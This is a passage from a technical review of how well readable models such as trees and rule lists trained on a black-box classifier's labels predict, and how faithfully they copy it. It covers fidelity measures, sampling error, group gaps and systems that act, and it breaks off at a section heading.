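So the comparison is poor evidence that the grey-box procedure predicts better than other kinds of self-labeling. It does support the more modest conclusion, perhaps more important to the doctor, that a single rule list can predict at least as well, on average, as several methods whose combined classifiers nobody could read.

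### Against a student without the black box's labels

Johansson, Sönströd and colleagues (2012) made the comparison that Grau and colleagues left out. Their method, oracle coaching, uses a strong classifier to label the cases that need a prediction, then trains a readable model on those cases, with or without the original training set. They tested it on 30 datasets, with random forests and committees of neural networks as the black boxes. The students were J48 (an implementation of C4.5) and JRip (an implementation of RIPPER).

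Oracle coaching made students significantly more accurate than training them on the original data alone. It also significantly increased the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. Students trained on both the original data and the pseudo-labeled cases also did significantly better than those trained on the pseudo-labeled cases alone. True labels evidently still add something after the black box has learned from them, and the grey box keeps them.

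Johansson and colleagues also looked at how closely the students matched the black boxes, and concluded that a more accurate black box would improve the students' predictions but closer copying would not. Adjusting the relative weight of the original and pseudo-labeled cases brought further gains. Grau and colleagues tested a different kind of weighting, which mostly distinguishes reliable pseudo-labels from doubtful ones. It may be more useful to adjust the weight of all the pseudo-labels relative to the true labels.

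However, oracle coaching has an advantage that the grey box ordinarily lacks, because its student trains on the same cases it will later be tested on, with the black box's predictions as labels. *One Tree to Explain Them All* applied the method with a random forest to 30 datasets and found that single trees were as accurate as the forest on those cases. That is useful if the doctor only wants diagnoses for the 900 patients already in her records. But the same tree may not match the forest on next year's patients, because the method fits the tree to those 900, while the forest can still generalize to others.

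The iterative variant of the grey box, which adds only the most confident labels in each round, was compared separately with readable models on six datasets, two each on school grades, banking and breast cancer. Its developers kept between 10% and 50% of the labels and combined three black boxes with two students, a Bayesian network and a randomized decision tree. The baseline was the same student in a self-training loop, where it produced its own pseudo-labels. Both the grey box and the baseline therefore learned from an enlarged dataset, and differed only in which model had labeled the added data.

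The black box was usually a better labeler than the tree itself when 10% to 30% of the cases had true labels. With 40% or 50% labeled, the two performed about the same, though on one breast-cancer dataset the tree that labeled its own data did better at both levels. This fits the expectation that a tree with enough true labels needs less help from the black box.

The other breast-cancer dataset points to the opposite limit. It has only 116 people, so labeling 10% of the training set gives about ten labels, and the grey box was barely better than the self-trained student. The developers attribute this to the black box making many mistakes when it has so little to learn from, which the student then learns. Overall, the grey box was slightly less accurate than a self-trained black box. It was clearly behind on the school grades but ahead on one of the banking datasets. These results only suggest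 a pattern, since they cover six datasets and are presented as charts.

### Better labels without extra cases

A black box can also relabel the cases that already have labels. This adds no cases, so it tests whether smoothing noise is enough to make a student more accurate. Löfström and Johansson (2005), in *Predicting the Benefit of Rule Extraction*, tried it on 27 datasets. They trained the tree learner CART on the true labels, then on the same cases with a black box's predictions as the labels. They repeated this over 50 random divisions of each dataset, with six kinds of black box, most of them committees of neural networks.

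Replacing true labels with a black box's predictions usually didn't make the tree more accurate. Löfström and Johansson counted a dataset as suitable for rule extraction if the tree trained on predictions was more accurate than the one trained on true labels in over half of the comparisons. Ten of the 27 datasets were suitable when they counted only the best labeler in each round, but only 6 were when they counted all six labelers, so a better black box clearly helps. When they recoded every feature as a set of yes/no questions, the numbers rose to 11 and 7. They thought a specialized extraction algorithm would succeed more often than CART.

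They then tried to predict which datasets would be suitable by training a small decision tree on a few features of each dataset, such as the number of cases per class and per input variable. They tested the tree on each dataset in turn, after training it on the other 26.

| How the data were coded | Labelers counted | Correct predictions (of 27) | Correct if the guess is always "unsuitable" |
|---|---|---|---|
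| Original | best | 19 | 17 |
| Original | all six | 19 | 21 |
| Yes/no | best | 20 | 16 |
| Yes/no | all six | 25 | 20 |

Rule extraction was more likely to help on datasets with many cases and many input variables but few classes. Predicting whether it would help worked well in only one of the four settings, and in another it was worse than always guessing "unsuitable". The tree learner also used a different minimum group size for each result, and with 27 examples such adjustment can make a method look better than it is. The doctor would learn more by holding back some of her diagnosed patients and testing both sets of rules on them.

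Frosst and Hinton had more success without extra cases, using soft labels. Their student was a soft decision tree, in which each question is a weighted sum of all the inputs and the answer is a probability. At node $i$, a case with inputs $\mathbf{x}$ goes right with probability

$$p_i(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{x}\mathbf{w}_i + b_i)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard sigmoid and the weights $\mathbf{w}_i$ and the constant $b_i$ come from training. Every leaf holds a fixed probability for each class, and the tree's prediction comes from the leaf that the case is most likely to reach. Because training adjusts the whole tree at once to match a target distribution, soft labels need no workaround here.

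On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, a decision tree eight questions deep had a test accuracy of 94.45% when trained on the true labels and 96.76% when trained on a mixture of the true labels and a neural network's probabilities (soft labels). The network itself reached 99.21%, so the soft labels closed about half of the gap. On positions from the game Connect4, soft labels raised the tree's accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60%. On a dataset of printed letters, they raised it from 78.0% to 81.0%, still well below the 95.9% of the networks that supplied the labels. The main limit there was probably the tree's form, which better labels can't change.

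These gains seem to conflict with Löfström and Johansson's results, but differences in method could explain this. Frosst and Hinton mixed the true labels with soft labels, which carry information that a single predicted class leaves out. They suggested adding unlabeled data but never tested it. An earlier algorithm for ordinary trees, *NeC4.5* (Zhou and Jiang, 2004), replaced the training labels with the outputs of a committee of neural networks and also used the committee to produce some extra training examples.

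Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, measured how much a black box's labels help students with different amounts of data. They trained pairs of identical neural networks on the same examples, one with the true labels and one with a teacher network's soft labels. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, students given a tenth of the teacher's training data reached 35.4% accuracy with true labels, and the teacher's soft labels added 25.5 percentage points. With all the data, students reached 74.4% with true labels, and soft labels added only 2.1 points. Hard labels from the same teachers consistently produced smaller gains than soft ones.

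These experiments support using a black box's labels when data are scarce less strongly than they first appear to, because only the student was short of data. The teacher had learned from ten times as many true labels and could pass on some of what they contained. The doctor's forest doesn't have this advantage, because it learns from the same 100 diagnoses as a tree would. In that respect her situation is closer to the case where teacher and student had equal amounts of data and the gain was about two points. The match isn't exact, since her student also gets 900 extra cases and the students in that case got none.

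Lanzillotta and colleagues also found a case where a weak teacher held its student back. Their teacher was a network trained on other images, with only its last layer adapted to each of six new tasks. On five of them, students did better with the teacher's labels than with the true ones. The exception was the largest dataset, 75,750 photographs of food, where the teacher's accuracy was 70.8%. Its student reached 75.1%, while a student trained on the true labels reached 81.8%.

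## Should the student match the black box or the truth?

The student should repeat the black box's mistakes for the auditor but not for the doctor. Yet for years researchers scored students on both accuracy and fidelity, as though a good student should maximize both.

### Zhou's dilemma

The 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle introduced the four criteria usually used to judge rules extracted from a neural network: accuracy, fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility. Rules are consistent if those from different training sessions classify test cases in the same way. They are more comprehensible when there are fewer of them and each has fewer conditions.

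In *Rule Extraction*, Zhou (2004) argued that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. An algorithm he had developed with colleagues produced rules with high fidelity and moderate accuracy in one configuration, and the reverse in another, so a user had to choose which to prefer.

He defined the two measures as

$$\text{fidelity} = 1 - \Pr[f_S(x) \neq f_B(x)]$$

$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \Pr[f_S(x) \neq y]$$

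where $x$ is a random test case, $y$ is its true label, and $f_S$ and $f_B$ are the predictions of the student and the black box. One patient is enough to show the conflict. Suppose the network calls an ill man healthy. If the rules also call him healthy, they gain fidelity and lose accuracy, and if they call him ill, they gain accuracy and lose fidelity.

Several researchers had already found that the rules they extracted from a network predicted better than the network itself. Zhou pointed out that raising the fidelity of such rules to 100% would lower their accuracy to the network's. For example, *NN2Rules* (2022) converts a network into a rule list that always gives the same answer as the network, so the two have identical accuracy.

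Zhou's remedy was to separate two goals. Rule extraction *using* neural networks aims for an accurate model that people can read, and the network is only a tool for getting one, so fidelity should be dropped as a criterion. Rule extraction *for* neural networks aims to understand a particular network, so accuracy should be dropped instead. Rules that predict better than the network are even undesirable in that case, because they don't show how the network works.

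Zhou thought the field's main goal was an accurate, readable model. He reasoned that people use neural networks because they predict well, so if another method predicts better, they should use that instead. This reasoning suits the doctor, who is choosing a model, but not the auditor, who has to examine the one the hospital already runs.

The same learning algorithms can serve both goals, but each goal requires judging the result differently. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) observes that methods for finding optimal trees and rule lists could produce surrogates if the black box's outputs replaced the true labels. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), a review, states the design goal for a surrogate as a balance between simplicity and faithfulness on a chosen set of inputs. This goal leaves out accuracy, as Zhou recommended.

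### Repaired and spoiled cases

With two classes, some simple bookkeeping shows how accuracy and fidelity are related. Whenever the student and the black box disagree, exactly one of them is right. Call a case *repaired* if the student is right and the black box is wrong, and *spoiled* if it is the other way round. As shares of all test cases,

$$\text{student accuracy} = \text{black-box accuracy} + \text{repaired} - \text{spoiled}$$

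$$\text{disagreement} = \text{repaired} + \text{spoiled}$$

Disagreement is 1 minus fidelity. Using the second equation to eliminate the spoiled cases from the first gives

$$\text{student accuracy} = \text{black-box accuracy} - \text{disagreement} + 2 \times \text{repaired}$$

If both accuracies and the fidelity are measured on the same test cases, we can calculate how many of the black box's errors the student corrected. Craven and Shavlik published all three numbers for TREPAN, their algorithm for growing a tree from a network's answers. On the heart-disease data, the tree was 81.8% accurate, the network was 84.5% accurate, and they disagreed on 5.9% of patients. The tree therefore corrected the network's error on (81.8 − 84.5 + 5.9)/2, or 1.6%, of patients, and misclassified another 4.3% that the network had got right. Out of 303 patients, that is about 5 errors corrected and 13 introduced.

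The table shows the same calculation for their other three datasets. Promoters are stretches of DNA where a cell starts reading a gene. The protein-coding task is to recognize the parts of DNA that encode proteins, and the voting data come from the US Congress. The last column is the share of the network's mistakes that the tree also makes.

| Dataset | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Repaired | Spoiled | Network's mistakes repeated |
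|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 1.6% | 4.3% | 90% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 5.7% | 8.7% | 40% |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 2.5% | 5.2% | 58% |
| Voting | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 1.4% | 2.8% | 83% |

The heart-disease and promoter trees are less accurate than their networks by almost the same amount, 2.7 and 3.0 points, but the promoter tree disagrees with its network more than twice as often. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how closely a tree copies its network. The promoter network is wrong on 9.4% of the data, and the tree classifies more than half of those cases correctly. That helps someone who wants to find promoters, but an auditor who studied the tree to learn where the network fails would miss most of the failures, even with a fidelity of 85.7%.

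With three or more classes, the student and the black box can also give different wrong answers. The right-hand side of the last equation then needs an extra term for the share of such cases, so the three published numbers are no longer enough to calculate how many of the black box's errors the student corrected.

### Is there a halfway point?

Many researchers continued to report a mixture of measures, which Bewley (2020) thought was confusing the newer field of explainable AI. His paper, *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, revived Zhou's argument in response. He focused on systems that act, such as software that drives a car, but the core of his argument applies to any black box. He argued that people should optimize the student for accuracy if it will replace the black box, and for fidelity if it will help them understand a black box that stays in use. He saw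 "no coherent halfway point" between the two. He called it "an actively bad result" when a student meant as an explanation predicts better than the black box, since the student may hide the black box's limitations.

This is a sound rule for choosing what to measure, but in training the two aims are often compatible. When the black box is right and the student is wrong (a spoiled case), making the student agree with the black box raises both fidelity and accuracy. The aims conflict only when the black box is wrong and the student is right (a repaired case), and there can't be many of those cases if the black box is nearly always right.

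In Frosst and Hinton's experiment on handwritten digits, for example, almost any change that brought the tree closer to the network would also have brought it closer to the truth. The network was wrong on only 0.79% of the test images, so the tree could have corrected it on at most that many. But the tree was 2.45 percentage points less accurate than the network, so it must have got at least 2.45% of the test images wrong that the network got right. Such images made up at least three-quarters of the disagreements between the two.

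Learning partly from the network also made that tree more accurate than training on the true labels alone. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (2018) found a similar gain when it compared trees trained on a network's raw scores with trees trained on the true labels, limiting both to a depth of 10 to keep them readable. The trees that learned from the network were more accurate at every depth tested, both on handwritten digits, where the network's accuracy was 99.25%, and on the game Connect4, where it was 86.62%.

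But copying a more accurate black box doesn't always produce the most accurate student. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted one linear formula to the network's predictions and another to the true costs. The models were scored with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The network scored 0.87 on the true costs. The formula fitted to the network matched its predictions closely, at 0.92, but scored only 0.67 on the true costs, compared with 0.78 for the formula fitted to the true costs.

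The direction of this result is plausible, because a student inherits the black box's systematic errors, but its size is suspicious. If all the fits and scores came from the same patients, these numbers would imply that adding a simple linear correction to the network could raise its score from 0.87 to about 0.98, which is hard to believe for medical bills. Chance or some detail of the fitting has probably exaggerated the gap.

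Eshbaugh's experiment on California house prices is more convincing. He trained a network on the middle 80% of districts by income and fitted a linear formula to its predictions. The formula predicted true prices clearly less accurately than the network in the middle range, but more accurately in the richest 10% of districts, which the network had not trained on. The formula matched the network about equally well in both ranges, with an $R^2$ of about 0.65, so the reversal could not be detected from fidelity alone.

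Equally accurate students can also differ a lot in fidelity. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, compared four ways of reducing a random forest to at most four rules, on 14 two-class datasets. Three of them had an average accuracy of 79% or 80%, but they disagreed with the forest on 5.4%, 9.7% and 10.7% of cases. Of these three, SIRUS disagreed least and the paper's own method disagreed most, yet the two were practically tied on accuracy. By the calculation above, the paper's method must have repaired nearly 3% more of the cases than SIRUS did and spoiled about as many more. The doctor has no reason to prefer either on these figures, but the auditor should choose SIRUS. Bonasera and Carrizosa note that earlier work on extracting rules from forests compared methods by predictive performance and neglected fidelity, so an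 auditor often has no fidelity figures to compare.

The fourth method, NodeHarvest, was the worst on both measures, with an accuracy of 68% and a disagreement of 17.9%. Poor students tend to do badly on both, and improving them usually raises accuracy and lowers disagreement. The choice between matching the black box and matching the truth matters more once the students are reasonably good.

There is at least one good reason to match both the black box and the truth in part, so Bewley's claim that no halfway point is coherent goes too far. Companies regularly retrain their models, and a new model that changes many predictions can disrupt whatever depends on them. In *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021) therefore aimed for the most accurate new model whose disagreement with the old one stays under a set limit. They proved that training under such a limit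 is equivalent to distillation with the old model as the teacher. The student learns from a mixture of the true labels and the old model's probabilities, much as Frosst and Hinton's tree did.

Their students were not meant to be readable, but the same aim makes sense for a hospital that has used a forest for a year and wants to replace it with a tree. The staff have learned when to trust the forest, and a tree that changes one diagnosis in ten could cause trouble even if it were slightly more accurate overall. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) adds that the most disruptive changes are those where the old model was right and the new one is wrong. Limiting these spoiled cases doesn't conflict with accuracy.

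In a similar case, *When stakes are high* (2020) proposes replacing a black box in an insurer's production system with a readable formula, which it scores on accuracy, fidelity and interpretability. Over six datasets, the formula's prediction error was on average 0.64% higher than the black box's. Under Zhou's rule, fidelity doesn't belong in that evaluation, but it would be reasonable to ask for if the insurer didn't want its customers' prices to jump when it changed models.

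### What the grey box is for

The grey-box classifier is described as an explanation, but it also replaces the black box. Grau and colleagues call the student a "surrogate" and write that grey boxes explain the domain by approximating the black box's predictions. In the doctor's case, the domain is heart disease, and rules about heart disease have to be true. *An Interpretable Semi-supervised Classifier using Rough Sets for Amended Self-labeling*, a sister paper, makes clear that the student also makes the final predictions.

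The grey box has the same stated aim as a replacement for the black box, which is to predict better than the same readable model trained on the labeled cases alone. Grau and colleagues tested this on 121 datasets in the original 2016 paper, but reported the result only as an average curve. With a random forest labeling data for a decision tree, the grey box had a considerably higher kappa than the plain tree when 5% to 70% of the training data had labels. The forest alone had a higher kappa still, so on average the student tree probably added more errors to the forest's predictions than it corrected.

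Neither the 2016 paper nor the 2020 one reports a fidelity score. The 2020 study's overall score, which it calls utility, weights kappa against the true labels at 60% and simplicity, which depends on the number of rules, at 40%. It does not include agreement with the black box. Zhou would approve of leaving fidelity out for a model that replaces the black box, though he would also have asked for a consistency score. Without a fidelity score, the doctor can't tell from these experiments how well her rules describe the forest. A rule list with a kappa of 0.56 might agree with the forest on nearly every patient or on far fewer.

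Fidelity would have been worth reporting even for a replacement, because measuring it requires no true labels. The doctor has only 100 diagnoses. If she holds back 20 of them to test her rules, each patient changes the measured accuracy by five points. But she also has 900 undiagnosed patients and could keep 200 of them out of the student's training. If the rules and the forest agree on 97% of those 200, their accuracies on those patients can't differ by more than three points, however many classes there are. She would still need diagnoses to find out how accurate the forest is, but she would know that her rules are about as accurate.

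## How should the student's fidelity be measured?

A tree that gives the same diagnosis as a forest for 95% of patients may have copied the forest closely, or it may have learned only that most patients are healthy. The percentage alone doesn't show which, and it can change a lot with the choice of test patients.

### Comparing labels

Most fidelity scores are the share of test cases to which the student and the black box give the same label. This measure is easy to understand but misleading when one class is much more common than the other. If the forest labels 50 of 1,000 patients ill and the other 950 healthy, a rule list that labels every patient healthy agrees with it on 95% of them.

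Cohen's kappa catches this if the forest's labels take the place of the true ones, because any student that always gives the same answer scores 0. Another option is the F1 score, which ignores the patients whom both models call healthy:

$$F_1 = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c}$$

Here $a$ is the number of patients whom both models label ill, $b$ the number whom only the student labels ill, and $c$ the number whom only the forest labels ill. The score is 1 if the two models label the same patients ill and 0 if they label none of the same patients ill. The table compares three possible students of this forest.

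| Patients the student labels ill | Of those, ill according to the forest | Same label | F1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 30 | 97% | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| 80 | 50 | 97% | 0.77 | 0.75 |

The student that labels 40 patients ill misses 20 of the forest's 50. The one that labels 80 ill finds all 50 but adds 30 others. Both have a fidelity of 97%. Neither F1 nor kappa shows whether a student mostly misses the forest's ill patients or mostly adds others, but the counts show this and take only one line in a report. F1 also depends on the class it is computed for. The student that calls everybody healthy scores 0 for "ill" but 0.97 for "healthy".

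### Comparing probabilities and scores

Equal labels can hide very different probabilities. If the forest puts a patient's risk of disease at 0.8, a student that puts it at 0.6 and a student that puts it at 0.99 both match the forest's label. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the probabilities are apart:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_j p_j \ln \frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

where $p_j$ is the black box's probability for class $j$ and $q_j$ is the student's. It is 0 for a perfect match, 0.09 for the student at 0.6 and 0.43 for the student at 0.99. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, report its average over the test cases alongside the share of equal labels.

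A decision tree leaf that contains only ill patients gives "healthy" a probability of 0. If the forest gives "healthy" a probability of even 0.01, the divergence is infinite. Adding one imaginary patient of each class to every leaf avoids this. A leaf with 60 ill patients then gives "ill" a probability of 0.98 instead of 1.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measures fidelity by the average squared difference between the student's and the black box's probabilities, a quantity that cannot exceed 1. If the black box's probabilities were the true risks, this quantity would equal the student's expected Brier score (the squared error of a probability forecast) minus the black box's.

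A squared difference gives little weight to disagreements near 0 and 1, which can matter a lot in medicine. Risks of 0.2% and 2% are only 1.8 percentage points apart, but the second is ten times the first. Log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, stretch the ends of the scale, so these two risks differ by 2.3, whereas risks of 50% and 51.8% differ by only 0.07. The average absolute difference in log-odds measures how far apart the models are. The average signed difference shows whether the student's risks are consistently too high or too low, but it can be close to 0 when large errors cancel out. Log-odds are infinite at probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence can be too.

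For a black box that predicts a number, such as a cost, the usual measure is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean of } (f_B(x) - f_S(x))^2}{\text{variance of } f_B(x)}$$

$R^2$ compares the student with a constant guess, so it depends on how much the black box's predictions vary over the test cases. Suppose a student typically misses the black box's cost predictions by $1,000. If those predictions have a standard deviation of $5,000, $R^2$ is 0.96. Among a group of similar patients, where the standard deviation is only $1,500, the same errors give an $R^2$ of 0.56.

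In Eshbaugh's results on California house prices, the linear formula's $R^2$ against the network fell from about 0.65 in the middle income range to 0.29 in the poorest tenth of districts. Eshbaugh concludes that the network's behavior there is highly nonlinear. That may be right, but $R^2$ would also fall if the network's predictions varied less in those districts. The average error in dollars would help separate the two explanations.

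### How often would unrelated models agree?

Stanton and colleagues warn against reading agreement as evidence of copying, because two accurate models will often agree even if neither learned from the other. In their example, one model is right on 75% of cases and another on 95%. Both are right on at least 70% of cases, so they must agree on at least that many. A model that is right on only 55% can agree with the 95% model on at most 60%. The 75% model's higher agreement is explained by its accuracy, so it doesn't show that the model is a better copy.

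Kappa doesn't solve this problem. It corrects only for the agreement expected if both models assigned labels at random, and two good models agree more often than that because both have learned to recognize heart disease.

A student's fidelity can be roughly checked against how often the two models would agree if their mistakes were independent. For two classes and accuracies $a$ and $b$, this expected agreement is $ab + (1-a)(1-b)$. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease tree and network would be expected to agree on 72% of patients, but they agreed on 94.1%. Their promoter tree and network would be expected to agree on 81% of cases and agreed on 85.7%, which is much weaker evidence that the tree had copied the network. This comparison still overstates how closely the student copied the network, because even unrelated models tend to make some of the same mistakes on difficult cases.

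Stanton and colleagues use a better control. They train another black box independently, train a student from it by the same procedure, and measure how often this student agrees with the original black box. Suppose the doctor's tree agrees with her forest on 94% of patients, and a tree trained from an independent forest agrees with her forest on 92%. Then only two percentage points of the 94% come from copying her particular forest.

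The tree still predicts the forest's diagnosis for 94% of patients. But a tree trained on another forest's labels would have matched this forest nearly as often, so an auditor could learn little from the tree about faults peculiar to this forest.

The other black box's independence should depend on what the auditor wants to know. Two forests grown from the same 100 diagnoses differ only in their random choices, and both may repeat a mistake that came from a misdiagnosed patient. If the auditor is looking for such mistakes, the control forest should learn from different patients. This is difficult when labels are scarce, since the hospital would have to split its 100 diagnoses between the two forests.

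### Sampling error

A fidelity score is an estimate from a sample. For a fidelity of $F$ on $n$ randomly chosen test cases, the 95% margin of error is about

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{F(1-F)}{n}}$$

If a tree agrees with the forest on 94% of 300 patients, the margin of error is ±2.7 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 91% to 97%. A second tree that scores 95% on 300 other patients may be no better. Testing both trees on the same patients gives a more precise comparison, because only the patients on whom exactly one tree agrees with the forest affect the difference.

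A student that matches the forest on all 300 cases could still disagree with it on up to about 1% of patients. The formula above wrongly gives a margin of error of zero in this case.

Measuring fidelity doesn't require diagnoses, so a hospital with 10,000 unused records could run both models on all of them and reduce the margin of error at 94% fidelity to ±0.5 points. This margin accounts only for the choice of patients and applies to one finished tree. Another run of the same procedure might produce a tree with a different fidelity.

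### Choosing the test inputs

A large enough tree can memorize the forest's answers on the tree's training cases, so fidelity should be measured on cases the student has not seen. The black box should not have trained on them either, because it is often unusually confident and accurate on its training data. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, split each dataset, using half to train the black box, 30% to train the student, 10% to adjust the student's settings and 10% for the final test.

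Testing on held-out records measures how well the student copies the black box on cases like those that occur in practice. To test the student across all possible inputs, researchers sometimes draw inputs uniformly, so that every combination of feature values is equally likely. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (Khouna, Ferry and Vidal, 2025) measured fidelity both ways for attacks that copy a model by querying it. The target models were random forests that predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend. The copies made by one attack matched their targets on 99% to 100% of the uniform inputs and 98% to 99% of the held-out records.

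That is a small difference, but the conditions made agreement easy. The data had only five features, none of them continuous, and the copies were themselves random forests, which can fit far more detail than a readable tree. With dozens of features, nearly all uniform inputs would be unlike any real defendant, and the two scores could be much further apart. Only an exact copy scores the same on any inputs. Another attack in the study produced one, with a proof that the copy and the target always agree.

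Made-up inputs can also be impossible. Burger added random noise to five numerical features of US census records and found that about 73% of the results broke a physical rule, mostly because they had negative capital gains or losses. When both values are zero, as they often are in the real records, noise makes each one negative half the time, so at least one is negative in three-quarters of cases. Adding noise that preserved the correlations between features made no difference, but drawing from the 150 most similar real records broke no rules. A fidelity score based on the noisy inputs would mostly measure how well the student matches the black box on impossible records.

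Cases near the black box's decision boundary, where its probability is close to 0.5, are usually the hardest to copy. Burger measured this with a neural network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. At each of 50 points on the boundary, Burger fitted a simple logistic formula to the network's outputs in the surrounding area. The average squared difference between the formula's probability and the network's was 0.054 over the whole area but 0.109 close to the boundary point, or typical differences of about 23 and 33 percentage points.

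Burger also compared the formula with a constant guess, using a score that works like $R^2$. The score was 0.74 overall and 0.26 close to the point. The overall scores look better because only 4.3% of the test inputs were that close. The doctor could use the forest's probabilities to find the borderline patients and report her tree's fidelity separately for those between, say, 0.4 and 0.6.

### Fidelity within groups

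A tree can copy a forest well for most patients but badly for one group. Balagopalan and colleagues looked for such gaps in fidelity in four datasets, using small decision trees and additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature, as readable students. The table shows the gaps in percentage points for decision trees trained on a neural network's outputs.

| What the network predicts | Groups | How far the worst group is below the overall fidelity | Average gap between groups |
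|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | 2 sexes | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | 5 racial groups | 11.5 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | 2 sexes | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 2 racial groups | 0.9 | 2.3 |

The additive model's worst gap was even larger, 13.5 points below its overall fidelity on the bar-exam data. Judging a student only by its overall fidelity would hide this gap.

The group that the student copies worst can be the larger one. On the income data, fidelity for the worse-copied sex was 1.1 points below the overall figure and 3.4 points below the figure for the other sex, which is possible only if the worse-copied sex made up about two-thirds of the records. Balagopalan and colleagues also found that training the tree on equal numbers from each group did not reliably reduce the gaps between groups.

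Some of the gaps may be partly due to chance. With 30 test patients in a group and a fidelity of 94%, the margin of error is about ±8.5 points, and the worst of five groups will look bad even if the student copies all five equally well. The study's significance tests don't rule this out, because they test whether the gap is greater than zero, and the gaps are defined so that they can't be negative. The income gap is more convincing, because that test set had nearly 4,900 people.

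The size of a gap between groups also depends on the measure. When a tree copied a logistic regression on the intensive-care data, the share of patients to whom both models gave the same label differed by 1.2 points between male and female patients. The area under the ROC curve, which depends on how the tree ranks patients, differed by 8.1 points.

A student can have equal fidelity in every group and still misrepresent how the black box treats those groups. Suppose the forest labels 30% of men and 30% of women ill, and the tree agrees with it on 95% of each. If the tree's only disagreements are to label ill some men the forest labels healthy, and to label healthy some women the forest labels ill, then it labels 35% of men and 25% of women ill. An auditor who read the tree would see a ten-point difference between the sexes that doesn't exist in the forest. Balagopalan and colleagues prove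 that, in general, the difference between two groups changes by exactly the gap between their average signed errors. Any audit for bias should therefore include the average signed error for each group.

Other studies suggest that the problem is fairly common. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, examined methods that rate the importance of each feature instead of training a student. They made small random changes to every feature except the five rated most important and measured how far the model's prediction shifted. A large shift means that the ratings missed features that affect the prediction. The size of the shift differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 combinations of dataset, model and method, where chance alone would produce about two.

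*Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) used simulated data to look for causes of gaps in fidelity between groups. The gaps grew when a group's training records did not represent the group as a whole, when the features related to the outcome differently in different groups, and when the black box lacked a relevant feature. The first could easily happen in the hospital, for example if doctors fully examined only the women with the most obvious symptoms.

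### Systems that act

A model that acts, such as software that steers a car, affects its own future inputs. If the student steers slightly differently from the black box, the car ends up in a different place, and the next decision is about a different situation. Bewley therefore distinguishes fidelity measures by the states on which they compare the two models, a state being the situation at one moment:

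- the states that the black box reaches when it is in control
- the states that the student reaches when it is in control
- states chosen for a particular question, such as emergencies

For an auditor, the natural default is to test the student on the states the black box itself reaches, because they show what the system does in use. Bewley also describes a stricter measure, which compares how often each model, when in control, meets a given state and takes a given action. Only a model identical to the black box can match it perfectly on this measure, and a readable student usually can't be identical.

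A student can agree with the black box on nearly all the states the black box visits and still get different results. In driving experiments that Bewley cites, the largest trees matched the original decisions on more than 99.9% of unseen cases, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. If a student has a 1 in 1,000 chance of disagreeing at each decision, it will disagree at least once in 63% of drives with 1,000 decisions. That disagreement may lead it into a situation that the black box never reached and the fidelity test never covered.

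Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, measured fidelity only on states where at least one power line was above 85% of its limit. Their black box was a neural network that had learned by trial and error to prevent overloads in a simulated grid of 14 substations, choosing among 219 actions. They trained a decision tree with 100 leaves on the network's choices in such states. The tree matched the network's first choice in 78.3% of test states, and in 99.9% when a match within the top three actions was enough.

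The tree's 78.3% agreement with the network is less impressive than it looks, because one leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and always gives the same action. If the test states were spread over the leaves in the same way, the other leaves account for at most 10.4 of the 78.3 points. A student that always chose that one action would then have matched the network in at least 68% of states, and the tree's kappa could be no higher than about 0.45. A random forest trained on the same data reached 63.3%, which is lower than that constant student would have scored. Dmitruka and Freivalds drew each training label at random from the network's probabilities, so the same state could appear with different actions, and they suggest that this hurt the forest's performance.

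The tree nevertheless ran the grid better than the network did, keeping it going for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 test runs, compared with 37 for the network. The network relied mainly on the load on the lines, while the tree relied mainly on how the equipment was connected. The tree is therefore a good replacement for the network, but an auditor who judged the network by the tree would rate the network too highly.

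### What a fidelity report should state

*Context-Adaptive Inference* has a checklist for explanations of existing models, which includes the data they cover, how the student was fitted and where it is known to fail. The review also recommends marking the regions where a student that describes the whole model is unreliable. For a tree or rule list trained on a black box's labels, a useful report would give:

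- where the test inputs came from, how many there were, and whether either model had trained on them
- the share of equal labels with its margin of error, and the counts for each combination of labels
- the score of a constant student, and that of a student trained from an independent black box
- a comparison of probabilities, if anyone will use the student's probabilities
- fidelity and average signed error for each important group, with the number of cases in each
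- fidelity near the decision boundary
- for a system that acts, which model was in control when the test states were collected

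## How much of the black box's behaviour does the student keep?

Suppose the doctor's rules disagree with the forest on 6% of patients. There may be too few rules to express what the forest does. The labeled patients may not be enough to determine which of several rule lists is the right copy. Or the learning algorithm may have missed a better list of the same length. It helps to know the cause, because labeling more patients won't fix a list that is too short.

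### When the student is too small

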